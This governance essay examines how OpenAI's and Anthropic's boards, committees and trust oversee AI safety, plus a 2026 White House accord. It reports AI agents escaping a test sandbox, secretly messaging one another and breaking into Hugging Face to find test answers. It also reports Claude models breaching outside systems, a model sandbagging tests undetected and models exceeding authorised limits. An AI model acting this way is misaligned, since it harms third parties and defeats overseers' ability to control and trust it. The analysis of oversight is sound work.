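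Whether the SSC can order OpenAI to stop a training run is less clear. The memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The better reading is probably that this includes pausing a training run, because pausing a run for two weeks is a milder step than cancelling a product. A lawyer for the company could argue instead that halting a release is the most the committee can do, and that the attorneys general would have mentioned training if they had meant to include it. The contract between the Foundation and the PBC might settle the question, but it is not public.

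OpenAI's own policies do not help much. The current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards, though it does apply to models that OpenAI uses only internally. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. This second policy largely concerns models released to the public, according to Not For Private Gain, and breaking it, unlike breaking the Preparedness Framework, exposes OpenAI to penalties in California.

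Even with clear authority, a committee would find training much harder to oversee than releases. A company launches a major model a few times a year after weeks of preparation, which gives directors an obvious moment to review it. Its researchers start, stop and restart tests so often that nobody would ask a committee before each one. To control training, the SSC would have to set rules in advance, such as which tests need a sealed environment, and find out when staff break them.

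### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the entry for 27 June comes from Not For Private Gain.

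| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during training | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continues | Staff trace it to a test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service | The security team repairs it, and its leaders don't realise that agents have been exchanging messages |
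| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | Nobody has yet connected it with OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads to an investigation | The security team identifies OpenAI's own models as the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | The SSC is receiving regular briefings |

The last row is the first mention of the committee in OpenAI's public account. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the strict new controls it was imposing and their impact. Three days later a spokesperson said that the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that it would discuss the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. As of early September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the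 committee about the earlier problems. It seems unlikely that anyone did, since even the managers who handled the crash on 5 July had not heard about them.

This was mainly a failure of information, and it began well below the board. At Blue Bell, managers had the listeria results and didn't pass them on. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the internet without permission, another team dealt with the resulting crash six weeks later, and nobody connected the two. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. Pike River's gas sensor had similarly stopped working, and a rule that managers must report every alarm doesn't help when the system that would raise the alarm isn't running.

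A simple reporting rule might still have helped. Boeing's directors were supposed to hear of serious incidents within 24 hours. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to any unauthorised internet access by an agent, the SSC would have learned of it about six weeks before the attack. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would have understood why the access mattered. The committee could have required stronger isolation, or required the monitoring software to run on every hacking test, neither of which would have delayed a product by much.

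The signs were less obvious at the time. In May the team had seen some messages and some forbidden web traffic, and an OpenAI employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee that received reports of every incident could have been overloaded, as Boeing's directors may have been. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own technical report as showing that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Someone whose job was to read such reports for the committee, and who wasn't responsible for getting the tests finished, would have had a better chance of noticing the pattern.

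### The pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, its next major model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

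The company restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and soon after to paying customers.

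OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pauses, the restart and the judgment about safeguards as things "we" did, without mentioning the SSC or naming who made these decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, does not mention the committee either. The SSC may well have reviewed Astra, since Kolter described a final review as normal practice, and OpenAI may have seen no need to say so. But the two documents are also consistent with managers deciding on the pauses themselves and telling the committee afterwards.

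An independent committee would have had plenty to discuss before this launch. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the intrusion. In tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test that tempted each model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions.

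But the *Safety overview* also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the reasoning that OpenAI's software reads, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when testers told the model to do it. Even so, good test results are somewhat less reassuring when a model can hide its intentions. The committee's authority to stop the release of a model that meets the company's thresholds seems designed for doubts of this kind.

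There was also no detailed standard to check the decision against. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, because the existing version did not specify what safeguards such a model would need. Astra reached that level before the update. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and in the meantime it worked out Astra's safeguards as it went along. Not For Private Gain rightly objects to this order. Managers who set the standard and judge whether they have met it, while a launch is waiting, will find it easy to conclude that they have done enough. A committee can correct for this only if it forms its own view of which safeguards are sufficient.

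The SSC had little time to do so. OpenAI published its full report on the intrusion on 26 August, two days before it restarted the large training run and eight days before it released Astra. The SSC was overseeing the review and presumably saw the findings earlier, so it may have had several weeks. Part-time directors could do a lot in that time with staff to help them, but much less if they had to rely on the managers' own summary.

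### Members, staff and time

The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Its first members included Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). By September 2024 he had left and Kolter was chair. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman. All three also sat on the PBC's board in 2026. If they were all still on the committee that summer, Kolter was the only member who did not sit on the board whose decisions the committee reviewed. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued that the committee needed more independence to work properly, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

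Few safety committees have had a more knowledgeable chair than Kolter, but the members all have other jobs and their remit is very wide. Kolter has said it covers "the entire spectrum of safety", and UNB gives examples ranging from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. There is no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

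The SSC has no known equivalent of a chief risk officer who works full time on OpenAI's risks and answers to the committee first. Research on banks suggests that this is a serious gap, since a powerful chief risk officer may reduce risk where a committee alone does not.

The Foundation could create such a post without anyone's permission. Under the California memorandum, the PBC must give the Foundation the employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So the SSC could probably have a few engineers with direct access to the monitoring software. Without them, the chair has to rely on his right to receive what managers send to the PBC's directors, so he won't hear about a problem if managers don't tell those directors.

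The committee's briefings also depend on how OpenAI organises its own safety staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for hacking risks, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

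The team's name matters less to the SSC than whether one person can explain how the risks relate to each other. Jain might be able to do that. But the intrusion happened partly because one group of staff did not know what another had seen, so if OpenAI did divide the work further, it chose an odd time to do it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, six days after the release of Astra, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting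 observer on the PBC's board. He therefore appears to be the second director whom the attorneys general wanted to keep off that board.

Christiano is much more worried about what his company makes than directors usually are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. The second figure implies a risk averaging nearly 6% a year over the two later years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow. He presents the numbers as a rough way of saying how big he thinks the problem is, not as the output of a model.

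He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research themselves. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, and the field might advance more in six months than it has in nearly a decade. He also argues that companies train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power, escape human control and hide what they have done. He thinks the recent incidents show that this worry is more than theoretical. A sudden acceleration would make such behaviour harder to correct and far more dangerous.

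He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He lists slowing development among the things a company can do on its own. He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Under the quad model, Christiano clearly has the expertise and motivation to monitor managers well, and he is more independent than the directors who sit on both boards. It is less certain that he has enough time, because the OpenAI Foundation says he is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model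 evaluations. Financial News (2026) also describes the recusal as applying to his government work, but reports that he has left the Center and advises another government office.

The recusal is sensible because Christiano could otherwise see a competitor's confidential test results while serving on OpenAI's board. But it is a loss for the public, because the government can no longer use him to design and run tests of the most advanced models, which was his job when he led AI safety at the government institute that became the Center. OpenAI now has a director who knows how its regulators think, and the appointment has fed suspicion that AI companies recruit officials to gain influence over policy.

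Christiano's vote may also matter less than his reputation suggests. If the other four members have stayed, three of the committee's five members sit on the PBC's board, and he and Kolter would need at least one of those three to win a majority. Christiano may make more difference by asking questions the others would not think of, particularly about training, where he knows the most and the committee's formal power is least certain.

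### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The incidents continued after he joined. In late September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

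Someone who thinks the SSC works could reasonably count this as a success. Three weeks after a very public launch, the company found a dangerous tendency in a finished product and gave up the revenue. The committee may have achieved this by deterrence, without a vote, because managers who know that Kolter and Christiano will ask whether a model obeys limits have good reason to withdraw it before the meeting.

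But OpenAI's managers also had strong business reasons to shelve the model. Their models had already broken into another company's systems, and a released model that did the same to a customer would have been far more damaging. In August the finance chief had told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would alarm new investors. On this view, managers shelved the model because the safer choice was also the more profitable one, much as a food company recalls contaminated ice cream once its customers are falling ill. They could release the next model when holding it back is no longer good for business.

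If the SSC is effective, it should sometimes hold back a model that is profitable, popular inside the company and only somewhat worrying, against the managers' wishes, as it may have done in the two cases Kolter mentioned. If managers are really in charge, the committee will delay models only when the managers don't much mind. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make that possible by publishing, for each major model, when the committee reviewed it, what it asked managers to change, and whether they did.

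## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that elects a majority of the company's directors. None of the trustees is a director, whereas at OpenAI most directors of the charity that controls the company also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees can't stop a release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they depend on the directors they elect. Since Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, those directors have also had to deal with public shareholders.

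### How the trust works

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it noted that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Directors therefore have good reason to put stockholders first, even though AI may bring enormous harms or benefits to people who have no contract with the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already let its directors consider those people, but nobody acting on their behalf could replace a director who didn't.

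The trust is supposed to fill that gap. Anthropic expected it to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on rare, extreme decisions. One example was making sure managers have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the trust's rules as Anthropic's lawyers and explain them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust should have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources that reasonably serve the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. Anthropic must also notify the trust before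 taking certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

So the trustees can find out a great deal if they know what to ask. Even the leaders of OpenAI's security team missed its agents' messages, and a trustee with a full-time job elsewhere would have had no reason to ask about them. The trustees' right to resources might help, since they could use it to pay for technical staff. Some commentators have suggested that the trust employ its own specialist, who would hold no shares in Anthropic and whom the company could not dismiss.

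### Five classes of shares

The trust can elect most of the board because Anthropic's classes of shares carry different rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes.

| Class | Main holders | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
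| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" |

Only Classes A and N give their holders a financial stake in the company. The general matters include electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust currently elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of those three.

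A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) points out that the first draft of the prospectus didn't give the founders this share, and that their control has no time limit.

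It does end if most of them leave. According to KSL, the Class F share then disappears and the board divides into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Electing a board in thirds slows a hostile takeover, but it could also slow shareholders who wanted to replace a complacent board.

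Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. After its crashes, Boeing agreed to have different people serve as chair and chief executive. Anthropic also separates the two jobs, but Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are siblings and both are founders of the company.

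### Dismissing the chief executive or stopping a release

An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus doesn't give the trust that power either. Only the board can dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei. The trustees would need four directors willing to dismiss him, and might have to replace some of the current directors to get them. If the other three directors supported him, all four directors elected by the trust would have to vote against him.

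After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He had a point, because Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders and OpenAI's did not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. At the time, the trust could elect only one of the five directors. The trust can now elect a majority, which gives the board the legal means to dismiss a founder, and the staff could still threaten to leave.

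According to Stokel-Walker, the prospectus doesn't make it immediately clear who decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale, and Kevin Frazier, an expert on AI law at the University of Texas, has seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy has given such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Delaware law, Anthropic's directors could still order a delay, as any company's directors could, but managers might release the model before the directors know there is a decision to make. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has been promised a right of approval.

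### Whether insiders can overrule the trust

In 2023 the company's lawyers described three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe and wanted it because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong.

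Critics argued that the failsafe might leave the trust with little real power, since a few large investors could perhaps combine to abolish it (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, LessWrong, 2024). In October 2026 loops looked for the failsafe in the company's certificate of incorporation and didn't find it. It must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

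Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it doesn't name the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote. His reading is plausible, because a share with no financial value exists only for voting, and changing the trust would be an obvious thing for employees to vote on.

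If he is right, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust on their own, which removes the critics' original worry. But the trust would then be weakest in a dispute with the founders. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could also vote. Trustees considering replacing the directors who supported Dario Amodei would know that he might respond by taking away their power to elect directors. The same override would protect the company if future trustees turned out to be foolish or corrupt, so it isn't obviously a mistake. But it means the trust can block the founders only as long as most employees, or whatever number the rules require, let it.

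### Who the trustees are

The trust has had four members since October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, Richard Fontaine of the think tank Center for a New American Security, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The fifth seat is vacant.

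Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Frazier thinks the founders' role in the selection could help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts have faded somewhat because Shah is the only one of the five still in office, but trustees must still consult the chief executive before choosing a new trustee.

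A more recent appointment is harder to defend. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee. But trustees should have no financial interest in the company, and the prospect of a senior job there is a kind of financial interest. Anthropic could remove that prospect by promising not to hire trustees for some years after they leave the trust.

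The trust's four trustees also include no one known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the fields trustees should know. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, is known mainly for that work. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees choose directors rather than judge models. Bernanke and Fontaine have spent years around powerful institutions and can probably recognise a director who won't stand up to management. Stubbs has served on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. But trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks. A trustee who can't follow a dispute about a model's safety will also find it hard to tell whether a director handled it well.

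Outsiders have trouble judging any of this while the trust agreement is secret. One critic had to request the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust is also party to a voting agreement, loops writes, which was unpublished in early October and might require the trust to choose directors in particular ways. The public can't enforce the trust's purpose in court either. The lawyers who designed the trust say that only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can do so.

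### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also elected Liddell.

Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company can't sell a product until trials have satisfied a regulator that it is safe enough, and its chief executive has to live with expensive delays. Few technology executives have worked that way. But he also has a very large company to run, and neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee includes Christiano and Zico Kolter, who could read a technical report on a model's behaviour and see what it left out.

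The committee's name suggests it covers business risks as well as the dangers of Claude. That would be a lot for two people, the same number that served on Pike River's safety committee. Anthropic could add a third director with technical training by filling its empty board seat.

### Empty seats

The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors in early 2024, two from July and three from November. It elected Jay Kreps, a technology executive, that year and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, but it did not use its right to elect a majority until 2026. When critics complained early on, the trust's defenders replied that it had no deadline and could take a few months to find the right person. That is a reasonable defense of a few months' delay, but the trust's main purpose was to elect a majority, and it went more than a year without doing so.

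The trust lost its majority again when Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four and a half months, he could have won a vote on the timing of a release with the support of the other two stockholder-elected directors, even if all three of the trust's directors had opposed him.

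The trust had vacancies too, with only three of its five trustees in place between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's appointment in October. No investor or founder is known to have stopped it from filling the board seat. The trustees had the power to fill it but did not, during a summer when Anthropic's models were breaking into other organisations' systems.

### The February 2026 policy rewrite

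Anthropic's main safety commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards it must have to the dangers its models pose. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

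The earlier policy required the board to approve any changes in consultation with the trust, so the directors could have refused the rewrite. The trustees' advice is not publicly known. The rewrite seems to have come before the directors elected by the trust formed a majority of the board.

Trustees who took safety very seriously could still have supported the change. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the most dangerous models may arrive almost as soon, built by companies that worry less about safety. Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning in the prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry has to do together. The trust's purpose is to make sure the company balances different interests, and it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a particular promise.

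But a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. Whatever the trustees thought, the episode shows that even when a trust decides who sits on the board, the board can approve the removal of a commitment that people expected it to uphold.

In a speech on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. He added that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). This sounds stricter than the policy, which would allow the company to carry on if a competitor were close behind and Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready. The speech isn't binding, so it would be up to the directors to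 hold him to it.

### Break-ins by Claude models

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. According to the Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

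At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted hacking evaluations with outside parties and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some training continued, but the pause probably slowed the company in a close race.

This pause shows that someone at Anthropic had the authority to stop risky training and was willing to use it. It is evidence that the board can prevent harm only if the directors ordered it, or if managers acted because they expected the directors to insist. But managers had strong reasons of their own to pause, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and another break-in could have frightened investors and customers. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same difficulty.

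To judge the board, it is more useful to know when the directors first heard about the break-ins. If the safety and risk committee learned of them in July, it had the same problem as OpenAI's committee, which apparently got no early warning either. Anthropic could easily have copied Boeing's 24-hour rule for reporting serious incidents, and it could also add break-ins to the list of matters it must notify the trustees about.

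### Money and the listing

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier. It sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The offering came to $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares alongside the listing. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

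Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out directors over a safety decision they dislike, however many Class A shares they buy. The company tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term". If the founders and the trust's directors agree to hold back a model, nobody can outvote them. This is the best argument for the design, and it doesn't depend on the trustees being experts.

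Pressure from computing bills is harder for Anthropic to escape than pressure from shareholders. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, or about 11 years of revenue at its October 2026 rate of $81 billion a year. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic needs to grow fast to pay for this, and better models bring in customers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build the next AI, the development that worries Christiano most.

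Anthropic could afford to delay a model for a few months. Before the listing, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Legal 500. Together with the new money, that would cover the next year's computing commitments about three times over, before any other costs. Its net loss of $104 billion in nine months is less alarming than it looks, because $94.3 billion of it reflects the rising value of financing agreements such as convertible notes. So if the directors decline to delay a worrying model in 2027, they won't be able to say that the company would have run out of money.

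Investors without votes can still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic spreads this risk better than OpenAI did then, because no single partner stands out as Microsoft did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names seven companies that bought shares in the private sale, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. However, Dario Amodei has said he would like to borrow money in future, and lenders who dislike a pause can refuse to lend or charge more.

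The people who would make the decision have money at stake too. At the offer price, the seven founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens the incentive but still leaves each of them with billions of dollars. The trustees have no such stake, but the directors they elect may. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings had share awards worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up was also interested in buying up to $300 million of shares. He can't get the fund's money back, so this is a smaller conflict than a personal investment of that size would be. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays critics' complaint that at least one director the trust elected has shown no visible concern about catastrophic risk.

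Anthropic's employees may be the group that matters most in a crisis. The listing made thousands of them rich on paper, but most holders must wait 180 days to sell all their shares, though they can sell some earlier in stages. Until about mid-May 2027, many employees will therefore have much of their wealth in shares they can't yet sell. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023. Some commentators have asked Dario Amodei to tell his staff, well before any dispute, that he would not manoeuvre against directors who tried to remove him and that employees shouldn't either. He would lose nothing by saying so now, while nobody is trying to remove him.

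## The White House accord and the law on AI developers' boards

OpenAI and Anthropic largely designed their own boards, though two attorneys general influenced OpenAI's. On 29 September 2026, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to have an independent board committee oversee the safety of their most capable models. The accord, which President Trump also signed, is short and has no legal force. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Several American states and the European Union have laws that bind AI developers, but most of those laws require little of directors.

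### Four layers and three lines

The companies mostly wrote the accord themselves. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of the final wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

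1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the people operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

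The accord's mention of training is useful because a committee should at least receive reports about both training and testing, even though it is unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee can halt either. The clause on hacking follows disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of incidents during testing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

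Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, compared the new processes to the financial controls of major corporations, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Many large companies organise such controls in "three lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board without going through the chief executive.

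At an AI developer, the researchers running a hacking test would be the first line and would have to keep the test isolated. Security staff in the second line would set the standard for isolation and watch for breaches. Internal auditors would pick a few tests at random and check whether the monitoring was switched on. OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and an auditor could have discovered that without understanding how the models worked.

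Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for this third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He wrote that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He called this an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

The accord's second layer looks much like internal audit, and the fourth layer mentions internal auditors, but the accord doesn't require the second layer's team to be independent of management. A company could give the job to safety staff who report to the head of research and would then be checking their own boss. The team must also make sure problems are fixed, so it may later have to judge repairs it arranged itself. Schuett's auditors would report to the board and leave the repairs to others.

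### What the accord leaves undefined

The third and fourth layers use the word "independent" without defining it. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, that the accord doesn't set out who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter requirements for assessors would probably bring her company business. Her criticism is still right, and the Wirecard case supports it. KPMG was well qualified and answered only to the supervisory board, but managers withheld the records it needed. The accord gives auditors no specific right of access.

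The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find either. Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Without published results or a shared method, outsiders won't be able to tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

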